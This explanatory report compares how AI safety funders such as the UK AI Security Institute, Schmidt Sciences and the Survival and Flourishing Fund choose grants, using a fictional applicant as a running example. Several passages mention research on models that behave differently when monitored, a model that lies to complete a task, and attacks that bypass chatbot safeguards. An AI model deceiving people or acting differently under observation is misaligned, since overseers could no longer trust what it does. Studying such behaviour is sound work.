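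- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict and steer.

Few reviewers could judge all three. Someone who can check the optimiser's mathematics may not know whether a theory of AI memory is sound economics, let alone which of the two would do more for safety. A panel can include an expert in each subject, but its members must still compare proposals that most of them only partly understand. At the first stage, AISI's researchers faced the same difficulty with about eight times as many applications.

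### The timetable and the lack of feedback

Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist about a week later. Full proposals were due on October 15, and decisions were to follow between November 5 and November 19. Projects would ideally start within two weeks of signing a funding agreement.

One week is very short for a first cut that removed seven in eight applications. If each were the maximum length, 800 expressions of interest would contain nearly a million words. Sponsors could have read some early, since applications opened in July, but researchers often submit close to a deadline. AISI has not said how many sponsors shared the reading or whether it met its own target.

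AISI and the UK government announced the grants in February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date and more than five months after applications closed. Successful applicants may have heard earlier, so the decisions may have been less delayed than the announcement. Even so, applicants could not have relied on the original dates when making plans, such as arranging for a postdoctoral researcher to start in December. The models Brandt proposed to test in September might also no longer have been the ones that mattered.

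AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. They could revise their proposals and try again in a later round, though AISI would reject exact copies. Without feedback, an applicant who had failed on feasibility could not tell whether the problem was feasibility or relevance, and might spend months fixing the wrong one. Writing comments for 700 people would have taken a lot of time. AISI's sponsors had already judged every application against the same five criteria, so telling applicants which ones they had failed would have taken much less.

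### How much money the project awarded

AISI has described the project's £27 million both as money available and as money awarded. In February 2026, it said that new partners had brought the "total funding available for alignment research" to £27 million, and the government also called the money available. AISI later wrote on the project's website that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round. It does not appear to have published a list of grant sizes that would show how much it spent.

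The later wording is plausible, because if 60 projects shared £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000, well within the planned range. But it is unclear whether the total includes the computing credits from Amazon. It is safer to treat £27 million as the size of the fund and the sum awarded in grants as uncertain.

If the coalition did award all of it, nearly half of the grants depended on money that partners added after the call opened. The original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 grants of the same average size, or a third of the shortlist. This is a rough estimate, because AISI could have funded more projects by making each grant smaller.

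### The second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer, and the project's website still listed that date in March. By August, AISI had changed the notice to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason in the notice, but said that it expected to run further academic grant programmes and told researchers to check its grants page.

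No replacement appears to have opened by October 2026, when the featured items on AISI's home page were about its own research and a partnership with Google DeepMind. Researchers turned down in 2025 therefore had no second round to enter, although AISI had offered to let them reapply. Nothing in the notice suggests that the grants for the 60 funded projects are at risk.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

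AISI's first scheme gave outside experts a much larger role. It funded work on systemic AI safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI that people already use or soon will, as opposed to making the models themselves safer. AISI ran the scheme with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder of research. Two parts of UKRI managed the reviews: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, which supports research by businesses.

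The scheme had a total budget of £8.5 million, according to BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (2024). The grant listing site Granted AI puts the first phase at £4 million, which matches AISI's early plan for around 20 exploratory grants of up to £200,000 each. A UK organisation had to lead every project, though up to 30% of the money could go to partners abroad. Each person could lead only one application.

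More than 150 external reviewers read over 300 applications and shortlisted 82, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist for merit and potential impact. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel. AISI chose the final 20 projects based on the panel's recommendations and the scheme's aims. It has not said how often it departed from the panel's advice.

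The Systemic AI Safety Grants had an overall success rate of just under 7%, close to that of the Alignment Project. Reviewers from outside both AISI and UKRI shortlisted about 27% of the applications, and about 24% of the shortlist won grants. About 22% of unsuccessful applicants had their proposals discussed by a panel, compared with about 6% in the Alignment Project.

AISI had good reason to rely on outsiders. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), its guide for applicants, states that one goal was to fund groups that AISI barely knew or had "so far underestimated". Staff are poorly placed to find such groups on their own because they tend to recognise the people and methods they already know. The subject also suited outside review, since the funded projects included work on AI in high-hazard industries, judicial decisions and smart wearable devices, and many people in the UK know those settings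 well. Far fewer people can judge a new theory of alignment, which may help to justify AISI's use of its own researchers in the later scheme.

AISI also reserved the right to use partial randomisation when drawing up the shortlist. Funders who do this usually let reviewers pick out the best and worst proposals, then draw lots among the rest. Reviewers don't have to rank proposals of nearly equal quality, which they can't do reliably, and unfamiliar applicants in the draw have the same chance as famous ones. AISI's account of the results does not mention a lottery, so AISI may never have held one.

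Shortlisted applicants got less help than they would have in the Alignment Project. They were due to hear in mid-December 2024 and had until January 9, 2025 to send a detailed budget and information about their partners. AISI and UKRI offered to answer questions, but the plan did not give applicants a Research Sponsor. The panel therefore saw proposals that AISI's researchers had not helped to shape, but newcomers had to find their own mistakes.

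AISI planned to use what it learned from these projects to choose larger grants in a second phase. It does not appear to have opened that phase, at least under the same name.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025 for research on problems such as cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The UK government described it as a £5 million programme. Universities and nonprofits in the UK and abroad could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, and AISI asked for research that would not happen without its money.

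The procedure was a faster version of the one AISI later used for the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants would learn within two to four weeks whether their expression of interest had succeeded, spend about two weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor, and receive a decision within four weeks of submitting it. The whole process would take about eight to ten weeks.

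AISI counted these periods from the date of each application, so it apparently judged proposals as they arrived. This is quicker for applicants, but reviewers must decide whether a proposal is good enough to fund without knowing what will be submitted later. AISI's public description does not specify who made the final assessment or include any role for UKRI.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
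|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Size of fund | £8.5m, with about £4m for the first phase | £5m | £27m |
| Largest standard grant | £200,000 | £200,000 | £1m |
| Who made the first cut | Over 150 external reviewers | Not specified | AISI's Research Sponsors |
| Who assessed full proposals | Expert panel | Not specified | Panel without the sponsors |
| UKRI's role | Managed the reviews | None mentioned | Coalition partner |
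| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Not published | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | Not published | 60 |

After three months, AISI reported over 100 applications and made several changes in response to applicants' comments. It had planned to pay researchers only when they finished their projects, which would have been difficult for small organisations, but switched to monthly payments in arrears. It also explained more clearly which costs it would cover and updated its list of priority topics.

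AISI does not appear to have published how many projects the Challenge Fund supported. The £5 million would fund 25 grants of the maximum size, or more if some were smaller, but there is no public evidence that AISI spent it all. When the Alignment Project opened in July 2025, AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants from both earlier schemes to apply to it.

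## Schmidt Sciences and jointly funded calls

Schmidt Sciences uses its own staff and external reviewers to judge AI safety proposals, but it has published much less about how they do this than NSF or AISI have. Since 2024 it has opened three rounds of what it now calls the Science of Trustworthy AI programme. It also helps fund the Alignment Project.

### The first two rounds

*SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda, set out the programme's original scope. Schmidt Sciences wanted better ways to test large language models, based on principles that would still apply to later models. It excluded policy research, red-teaming (trying to make models misbehave), new methods for making models safer, and catastrophic risks such as AI systems that copy themselves. It also excluded most formal verification, the mathematical approach that had suited NSF's call. It doubted that conventional proofs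 could establish important safety properties of the largest models, and it knew that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to fund such work. A proof-based proposal could therefore be in scope for NSF but out of scope for Schmidt Sciences before any reviewer had read it.

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences named 27 projects in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). If they shared the programme's full $10 million, the average grant was about $370,000. The programme also offered computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, who both advise the Alignment Project, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*. Schmidt Sciences did not say how many people applied or how it chose among them.

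The foundation may have applied its exclusions loosely. Its programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists first-round projects called "Formal Verification of Software" and "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity", although the draft agenda ruled out conventional formal verification and research into models' cybersecurity capabilities. The titles are weak evidence, since both projects may have approached these subjects in ways the agenda allowed.

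The second round began in April 2025 with *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), a request for expressions of interest in work on models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. The programme page lists 20 projects from this round. One appears to be Aylin Caliskan's study of whether language models reason towards conclusions they already favour, as people often do. Caliskan received $300,000, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

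The second round also includes a project called "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models". The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching, so the project sounds close to what Lena Brandt, the fictional researcher, wants to study. She could expect Schmidt Sciences to be interested, but she would have to explain what her experiments would add.

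### The 2026 call

By 2026 the foundation's priorities had changed considerably, and methods for making models safer, which had been out of scope in 2024, were now central. Its new agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), has three aims: to explain and forecast misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended; to develop tests and remedies that still work under new conditions; and to find ways of overseeing AI systems that outperform their human supervisors and of managing the risks when several systems interact. Schmidt Sciences drew on advice from experts in universities, industry and nonprofits when it wrote the agenda, so outsiders may have had as much influence then as they did when reviewing proposals.

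Applicants had until May 17, 2026 to request up to $1 million (Tier 1) or $1 million to $5 million, and possibly more (Tier 2), for projects lasting one to three years. The foundation was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 proposals and set a higher bar for them, though it used the same six considerations for both tiers. In Tier 2, it gave priority to projects that were a main focus of the lead researcher's work. It preferred, in general, collaborations between several research groups.

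The table gives the six considerations from Schmidt Sciences and what each might mean for Brandt. Her £400,000 project would fall in Tier 1.

| Consideration | What the foundation looks for | What Brandt might need |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the research agenda | Engagement with the purpose behind its questions | Little extra, since the agenda covers models that react to being monitored |
| Scientific quality and rigour | Sound methods and findings that apply widely | Tests on several models, in case one is unusual |
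| Potential impact | A plausible argument that success would reduce risks from the most advanced AI | An account of how developers would use her results |
| Feasibility and scope | A project that suits its budget and length | A few experiments she can finish in two years |
| Team expertise | Relevant skills and enough time | Proof that she isn't overcommitted elsewhere |
| Cost effectiveness | A reasonable, well-justified budget | A good reason for each large expense |

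Staff and reviewers weighed these considerations "holistically", with no published weights or pass marks. Two reviewers could therefore follow the instructions and still reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal if one cared most about rigour and the other about impact.

Each decision matters more in the larger tier. Four $5 million grants would use up all the money Manifund expects the foundation to give in 2026, and one equals about 13 average grants from the first round.

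### Why proposals fail

Schmidt Sciences published four common reasons why proposals are not competitive:

- The proposal has no core focus.
- It offers a tool, benchmark or evaluation without a credible argument that the results would be valid.
- It describes its methods vaguely ("we will explore…") and does not specify experiments, analyses and baselines.
- It does not make clear what would happen if the project succeeded, or what researchers would learn if it failed.

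Under the 2026 agenda, a good evaluation has to measure the property it is meant to measure, predict how a model behaves with real users, and remain informative after developers train their models to pass it. A test of honesty that counted a model's correct answers to a thousand factual questions would mostly measure knowledge. A model could do badly because it doesn't know the facts, while a knowledgeable model could score perfectly and still lie when lying helped it complete a task. Even a better test of honesty might not meet the other two requirements.

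Brandt's main risk would be vagueness. She would need to name the models, describe the inputs with and without signs of monitoring, and say how large a difference in behaviour would matter. She would also need to plan for finding no difference, which could mean that the models behave the same whether or not they are monitored, or that the inputs meant to seem unmonitored were unconvincing.

This advice probably helps newcomers, and AISI could easily have published a similar list after its first round. But all four reasons concern how well an applicant has designed or explained a project, so they don't show how often a clear, well-designed proposal fails because reviewers disagree with the applicant about how AI is likely to go wrong.

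### What Schmidt Sciences has not published

The foundation has not published how many external reviewers read each proposal, who they are, or whether they give scores or meet as a panel. Nor has it explained how staff settle disagreements between reviewers or who makes the final decision. The *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) deals mainly with eligibility, budgets and payment. Its only rule that bears on review is a ban on letters of support, which stops applicants from relying on endorsements by well-known colleagues.

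Suppose two external reviewers admire Brandt's proposal and a third thinks it would reveal nothing about future models. At NSF, Brandt would know who weighs the three opinions and could read the reviews afterwards. Staff at Schmidt Sciences might average the opinions, ask for a fourth or side with the reviewer they trust most. Any of these could be sensible, but applicants cannot tell which to expect, and researchers who study peer review cannot check whether the choice works well.

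A private foundation has less duty to explain itself than a public agency. Secrecy may make reviewers more candid, and it lets staff change the procedure without rewriting public rules. The foundation could keep these benefits and still publish the number of applications, the number of reviewers per proposal and the job title of whoever decides.

In *AI Use and Guidance* (2026), a policy dated September 2, Schmidt Sciences said that it reviews thousands of proposals a year across all its programmes and may use AI tools to support their "administration, analysis, and evaluation". The policy appears to allow the tools both to summarise proposals for human readers and to score them. The tools must protect confidential material, and reviewers may not upload proposals to public services that could retain or disclose them. Schmidt Sciences also restricted each lead researcher to two new proposals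 per call in a calendar year to limit the number of applications. The 2026 safety call had set no such restriction.

Some of the foundation's staff are specialists who can judge the science themselves. Peter Hase, for example, is a safety and interpretability researcher who has worked at Anthropic, Google and Meta. He announced in July 2025 that he had become a visiting scientist at Schmidt Sciences (Hase, 2025). His staff page, *Peter Hase*, now lists him as a Senior Science Associate working on the Science of Trustworthy AI programme, with a visiting post at Stanford. The foundation has also advertised for visiting fellows whose work could include assessing proposals on AI safety and other subjects.

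An active researcher can tell whether a critical external review has found a real flaw or reflects a preference for another method. But they may also know many of the applicants or work at a university that applies. The call and FAQ do not include a conflict-of-interest rule for such cases, though the foundation may well have an internal one.

Staff keep considerable control after an award. The foundation usually pays for a long project through a series of one-year gifts, each dependent on reported progress. According to Schmidt Sciences, gifts involve less paperwork than conventional grants and make it easier to adapt to changing circumstances. They also limit the cost of a mistake, because the foundation can stop paying for a $5 million project after the first year. But researchers may have to hire people for several years with only one year of money. The foundation may pay for several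 years at once where universities or national laws require full funding before a postdoctoral researcher is hired.

Applicants to the 2026 call were due to hear the outcome in the summer. In late September the Schmidt Sciences programme page still listed only the 47 projects from the first two rounds, so it is not yet possible to see whether the new priorities changed who won.

### The AI2050 fellowships

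Schmidt Sciences also runs AI2050, a fellowship programme that asks researchers to imagine that AI has greatly benefited society by 2050 and to work on the problems that would have to be solved to get there. Researchers cannot apply for it. According to *Fellows Community*, the programme's list of fellows, the foundation uses a closed nomination process and normally sets aside five awards a year for established researchers and 15 for people earlier in their careers, though it often exceeds these numbers. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported 28 fellows in 2026, six senior and 22 early-career.

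AI2050 also uses external experts. *Associate, AI2050*, a job advertisement from the foundation, describes a staff member who would manage the selection process, help assess candidates and their proposals, research candidates' backgrounds and coordinate expert review. Fellows receive three-year awards for specific projects, so reviewers still have ideas to judge. The main difference is that a researcher must first be nominated.

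Many fellows work on subjects other than AI safety, including economics, biology and art, but several are well-known safety researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI. Surya Ganguli, a 2025 senior fellow, also shares one of the Alignment Project's grants.

Closed nominations spare people from writing applications that fail, as hundreds did in the Alignment Project. Choosing people also makes sense when reviewers can recognise a good researcher more easily than they can predict which project will matter. However, closed nominations favour researchers the nominators already know. The early-career awards reduce the advantage of age and seniority, but a talented newcomer without connections cannot ask to be considered.

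### A joint call on multi-agent safety

In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, in a call worth up to $10 million, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind explained that millions of AI agents from different organisations may soon negotiate and trade with each other, while most safety tests examine one model at a time. The partners wanted realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces, studies of how groups of agents behave, stronger systems for establishing agents' identity and reputation, and ways to monitor large numbers of agents.

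The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes two tiers of grants, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. Applications closed in August, and the partners planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* contains the detailed rules. Six of the eight considerations closely match those in Schmidt Sciences' own 2026 programme. The other two are "philanthropic fit", which requires applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, and a provision that lets each funder take its own considerations into account.

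The partners again promised to judge proposals "holistically", but this time did not mention external reviewers. They said the parties supporting the call would consider the applications, and a "specific party or parties" would fund each successful project and could attach further conditions. The $10 million is therefore probably not a single pot that one panel divides. The Cooperative AI Foundation did not publish how much each partner would contribute, how the partners would allocate projects, or whether one partner could fund a proposal that the others disliked.

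Applicants to a jointly funded call do not know in advance which partner might choose them, and this affects how they write their budgets. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to 10% of an award, but only for projects that it funds itself. The safest course is therefore to keep indirect costs within that limit.

Google DeepMind may have more influence in the multi-agent call than OpenAI says it had in the Alignment Project, or than NSF's philanthropic partners, who could only observe the reviews. A company that develops AI agents may therefore help decide which research on their dangers to fund. Its researchers know the technology well and are in a good position to judge whether companies would solve a problem without charitable money, but they may also have a commercial reason to prefer certain findings. The three partners from outside Google reduce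 this risk, though how much depends on voting rules the partners have not made public.

The AI Safety Fund, an older joint scheme, began with more distance between the companies and the grants. Its supporters included Schmidt Sciences, other philanthropic donors, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over the fund's management. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security. External experts can still review proposals under the Forum's management.

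## The case for panels

After a three-year review, the National Science Board (2025) concluded that competition judged by experts is the best way to award research money. The Board sets policy for the system it reviewed, so its conclusion is not decisive. The four arguments for panels concern accountability, openness to newcomers, the errors of individual judges and the influence of donors. Accountability matters most to public funders, but private foundations have reason to care about the other three.

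### Explaining decisions about public money

Taxpayers who dislike NSF's choices cannot stop funding it, as donors to a private fund can, so a public funder owes an explanation to the legislators who approve its budget and the applicants it turns down. A panel helps provide one because several people with no stake in the outcome compare the proposal with published criteria and write down their reasons. An official who relied on personal judgement might only be able to ask for trust. A former chair of the National Science Board writes in *Merit Review* (2025) that it is no longer enough to say "trust us, good things will happen".

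However, a funder can use a panel without explaining its decisions. AISI had a panel for the Alignment Project but gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. Explaining decisions also doesn't require a panel, since a single grantmaker could publish reasons for every decision.

Reviewers' reasons may also be worth less than they seem. Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021) argue in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* that grant review forces applicants and reviewers to make claims about future research that they cannot justify. They point out that scientists badly misjudged the importance of continental drift and of the bacteria that cause stomach ulcers. Their paper is an opinion article about science in general, and they admit that researchers have rarely studied most of the practices they criticise. But their point is hard to dismiss in AI safety,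 where reviewers often have to guess how future systems will behave.

Panels do not always satisfy legislators either. NSF's grants normally go through merit review, but Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, still attacked the agency's choices. He used keyword searches to argue that over a quarter of its new grants in 2024 promoted far-left views, according to *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025). Democratic staff on the House Science Committee criticised his method. Merit review did at least give NSF's defenders an answer. Jesus Soriano, a programme officer who leads the agency's staff union, responded to the administration's changes by saying that the system judges proposals on their merits and without conflicts of interest. It would have been harder for him to defend the agency if its officers chose every grant alone.

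### Reaching people the funder does not know

A grantmaker who finds projects through personal contacts may never hear of a talented researcher at a small university. With an open call, that researcher can apply without an introduction and see from the published criteria what to demonstrate. When someone asked a useful question about the Alignment Project, AISI removed any details of their proposal and published a general answer, so that well-connected applicants would not have better information. The project's call drew applications from far more institutions than one grantmaker could have found through contacts.

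This is due to the open call, since AISI's own staff rejected most applicants before the panel met. Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on its own staff, also runs open calls, such as Project Tailwind. Reviewers can still prefer familiar people in an open call. AISI told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had successfully delivered work in the field. This is a reasonable test of competence, but it favours people who are already in the field. In his 2025 order on federal grants, President Trump told agencies, many of which had used peer review for decades, to fund a broad range of recipients instead of "a select group of repeat players".

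Open competitions also take up a lot of researchers' time. Conix and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants to Australia's main medical research funder spent over 500 years of working time on proposals in 2013. That time was worth about €41 million in salaries, and the funder awarded about €226 million, so applying cost roughly 18 cents for every euro awarded. AISI's short expressions of interest probably took much less time to write, though most applicants still received no funding.

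A panel makes a funding call more open when its members know people and methods that the funder's staff do not. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants had 150 external reviewers, who could widen the call in a way that a small internal team could not. The National Science Board similarly wants NSF to recruit reviewers from a wider range of industries, research institutions and regions.

### Averaging out one person's mistakes

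A panel's average score can be more accurate than one reviewer's. Suppose a perfectly informed judge would give a proposal seven out of ten, and a typical reviewer's score is two points too high or too low. A grantmaker working alone might then give it a five or a nine. If four reviewers make unrelated errors, their average will typically be wrong by only one point. Averaging also dilutes individual preferences. If one reviewer values only mathematical proof and marks the proposal down for lacking it, the other three can outweigh that score. A panel also makes favouritism harder, because someone who wants to help a friend has to persuade colleagues.

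Averaging scores only works if the reviewers' errors are unrelated. If all four reviewers come from the same research tradition and take off a point because Brandt offers no proof, the average will also be a point too low. This can happen when a programme officer chooses similar reviewers, or when everyone in a panel meeting moves towards the view of the first confident speaker.

Reviewers also have to agree on what they are judging. In the Board's survey, 96% of NSF staff said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% said the same about broader impacts, the criterion that covers whether a safety project would prevent harm. The survey covered staff, so outside reviewers may see things differently. If one reviewer scored a project on its chance of preventing a catastrophe and another scored it on how many students it would train, the average of their scores would not measure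 either.

Averaging also gives poor judges as much weight as good ones. Ian Banks, science policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Zhang that one person with a developed taste for worthwhile science can do much better than a panel and use far fewer resources. If a funder knew who that person was, adding three mediocre reviewers would make its decisions worse. But good judges of AI safety research are hard to identify, because a funder may wait years to learn whether a project reduced any risk. A funder that cannot tell whose judgement to trust is safer with several reviewers.

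### Keeping donors away from the decision

AI companies have the money to support safety research, but they have an interest in what it finds. A study showing that a company's model deceives people could drive away customers or lead to regulation. A company that chose the grants could avoid funding such studies without interfering with anyone's results. A panel can prevent this if its members come from outside the company and they decide which studies the company's money supports.

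NSF set up a strict version of this arrangement in 2019, when Amazon helped pay for a $7.6 million round of grants on fairness in AI. Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or receive information about individual proposals (NSF 2019). It would see only summary figures, such as the number of proposals and how many received each rating. After selecting the winners, NSF would give Amazon their names and budgets so that the company could pay its share. These rules were stricter than those for the philanthropic partners in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, who could read proposals and anonymous reviews.

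Some researchers still objected. Amazon was disputing an MIT study that found its image recognition software could not reliably identify the sex of people with darker skin in some situations. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington complained that the arrangement let Amazon "piggyback" on NSF's peer review, according to VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*. Weber thought Amazon should give NSF the money, but Amazon would instead pay researchers through its own agreements with them. Amazon staff could also advise projects by invitation, although NSF said they would not try to control or direct the research.

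Strict panel review protects only the choice among submitted proposals. It cannot stop a company from gaining prestige through its donation or from choosing which subjects to support. Even if every funded project were honest and excellent, the questions the company least wanted answered might go unfunded because no call for proposals included them.

The Alignment Project gives companies more room to influence even that choice. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and AISI lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already partners when the call opened. AISI announced OpenAI and Microsoft as new partners in February 2026, five months after applications closed, so those two were less likely to have shaped the call. OpenAI has said its money did not influence the selection process. Another partner,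 Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant.

The other three companies do not appear to have made similar public statements. No public evidence shows that any of the four used its right to score applications. The companies may have left every decision to AISI and the panel, but the published rules did not require them to.

Donors can also affect projects after the panel has finished. AISI said projects with venture capital might face extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive information. Researchers own any intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a licence it can pass on to others. AISI's published guidance does not specify whether donor companies could receive such a licence.

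A fund's independent administration can end, as the AI Safety Fund's did in 2025. The fund supports, among other things, outside tests of the most advanced AI models, including those of the companies that helped to pay for it. The Meridian Institute originally administered it "independently", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. When the companies' own industry body took over from Meridian, the fund lost the outside organisation that stood between the companies and the grants.

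### Advisers with ties to applicants and donors

In a small field, the people best qualified to judge proposals often apply for grants themselves, advise funders or work with AI companies. Two members of the Alignment Project's advisory board have such ties. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which received one of the project's 60 grants. Zico Kolter was on OpenAI's board in February 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. OpenAI announced its contribution to the project a year later. Schmidt Sciences, another of the project's backers, has also funded research by both of them (Schmidt Sciences, 2025).

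These ties do not show that anyone acted improperly. Schmidt Sciences described the board's role as guiding the project's "strategy and vision", and AISI's instructions to applicants gave board members no vote on grants. No public evidence shows that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero, or that Kolter took part in any grant decision or in OpenAI's decision to contribute. AISI identified Bengio as LawZero's founder when it announced the grant.

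AISI's published rules on conflicts of interest are very short, though it may have more detailed internal ones. It promised to consider conflicts from the first quality review onwards, but did not define a conflict, explain what would happen to a reviewer who had one, or say whether the rule covered the advisory board. Covering advisers matters because a project's strategy can favour some kinds of research before anyone applies, and a rule that covered only votes on grants would not address this.

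In its 2019 call, NSF required applicants to list everyone involved in a project, including unpaid collaborators and members of the project's advisory committee, so that staff could check for conflicts with reviewers. AISI asked only for "key collaborators" on its form for expressions of interest.

Excluding everyone with ties to an AI company would prevent some conflicts of interest, but it would also deprive panels of valuable expertise. Kolter's project for Schmidt Sciences studies why attacks designed for one AI model often work on others, and his earlier research showed how to get around the safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. Few people are better placed to judge whether a new safeguard would hold. A funder can keep such experts on a panel and ask them to step out when the panel discusses proposals from their own organisations, close collaborators or direct rivals.

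### What a panel needs

Panel review works only if the panel is independent. Its members should have no personal stake in the proposals they judge, and donors should not be able to change the panel's scores. A funder could make independence easier to check by publishing its conflict-of-interest rules before a call opens and the panellists' names after the round ends, when applicants can no longer lobby them.

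Some panellists must also be able to assess whether a project would reduce a serious risk if it succeeded, not just whether its methods are sound. Panellists should hold different views about how AI might go wrong, since otherwise the average score will mostly reflect the view they share.

Outsiders find it hardest to tell whether a panel actually influences the decision. COSSA reported that NSF has made panel reviews optional, and Trump's order says that agencies may use peer review for advice but that reviewers' recommendations should not be "routinely deferred to". Even the National Science Board wants programme officers to have as much power over decisions as possible, so it is not asking for binding panel rankings. Advice can still influence decisions if officials must give written reasons for rejecting it and the funder reports how often they reject it. Otherwise, a funder could convene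 a distinguished panel and still fund the projects that its staff or donors had wanted from the start.

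## Single grantmakers and the case for them

Most of the money for AI safety passes through funders that rely on their own staff. Some let one named person choose a grant, or even design a research programme. Supporters of this approach argue that it finds better research as well as saving time.

### How discretionary funders decide

At Coefficient Giving, a programme officer usually finds, investigates and recommends a grant. Senior leaders must formally approve the recommendation, but they often defer to the staff who know the subject best, according to the funder's *Hits-Based Giving*. Experienced staff can approve some grants themselves at short notice. Investigators write down their doubts, forecast each grant's chance of success and track how those forecasts turn out.

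If Lena Brandt, the fictional researcher, approached such an officer, the officer could question her several times, call her former colleagues and suggest a larger project. The leaders who approve the grant would know her mainly through the officer's account.

ARIA, the UK research agency, gives one person more control over the research subject. It hires programme directors for limited terms, and each director chooses a goal, designs a programme around it and assembles the teams. David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims to use mathematical models and proofs to check whether an AI system's actions are safe. Brandt's experiments would not have fit his programme, however well she designed them.

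At the now-closed Long-Term Future Fund, the managers shared the decision. One manager investigated each application, the others scored it, and the fund paid for applications with a high enough average score. This resembled a panel, except that the managers also ran the fund and could see how its earlier grants had turned out.

Regranting spreads the decisions over more people, though Manifund reviews each regrantor's recommendations before sending any money, according to its *AI Safety Regranting*. Manifund mostly avoids inviting professional grantmakers, because they can already direct money to projects they like. It explained that it made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy partly because Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000; a regrantor can approve a grant of a few thousand dollars.

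### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Each recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund states how much they value every extra dollar for an applicant, and this value usually falls as the applicant receives more. An algorithm then allocates the money.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, control $200,000 each, and the algorithm works in blocks of $100,000. (The real process uses much smaller steps, and the donors influence how much each recommender controls.) Ana and Ben give these values to three applicants:

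| Applicant | Ana: first block | Ana: second block | Ben: first block | Ben: second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | 10 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Theory group | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Training course | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The algorithm lets them take turns:

1. Ana's first block goes to Brandt, whom she values most.
2. Ben also likes Brandt, but she already has one block and he values a second at only 2. His money goes to the training course, at 7.
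3. Ana values a first block for the theory group (6) more than a second for Brandt (4), so she funds the theory group.
4. Ben's last block goes to the course again, at 5.

Brandt and the theory group receive $100,000 each and the course receives $200,000, although Ana thinks the course is worthless. If the algorithm had averaged the recommenders' values, Brandt would have received $200,000 and the other two $100,000 each. The method lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that a colleague would reject, but it still stops recommenders from giving an applicant more than they think it can use.

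In practice the fund also uses some averaging. It recommended $63.1 million in its main 2026 round, and Manifund reports that $10.4 million of this came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose name suggests it averages the human recommenders' values. The donors' preferences matter too. The fund had expected one of its three groups of recommenders, the Freedom Track, to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the final figure was $31.2 million.

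Lightcone Commons, a scheme announced in July 2026, uses a similar process and adds "direct grantors", who can make immediate grants on their own. The next round repays them from the first money it allocates to the same project. A direct grantor who backs a project no evaluator wants to fund would presumably lose that part of their budget, which gives them a reason to be careful.

### Bets that a committee might refuse

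In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out the best-known argument for taking risks with grants. He wrote that the organisation was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible benefit was large enough. He expected a few big successes, or "hits", to make up for many failures, as they do in venture capital.

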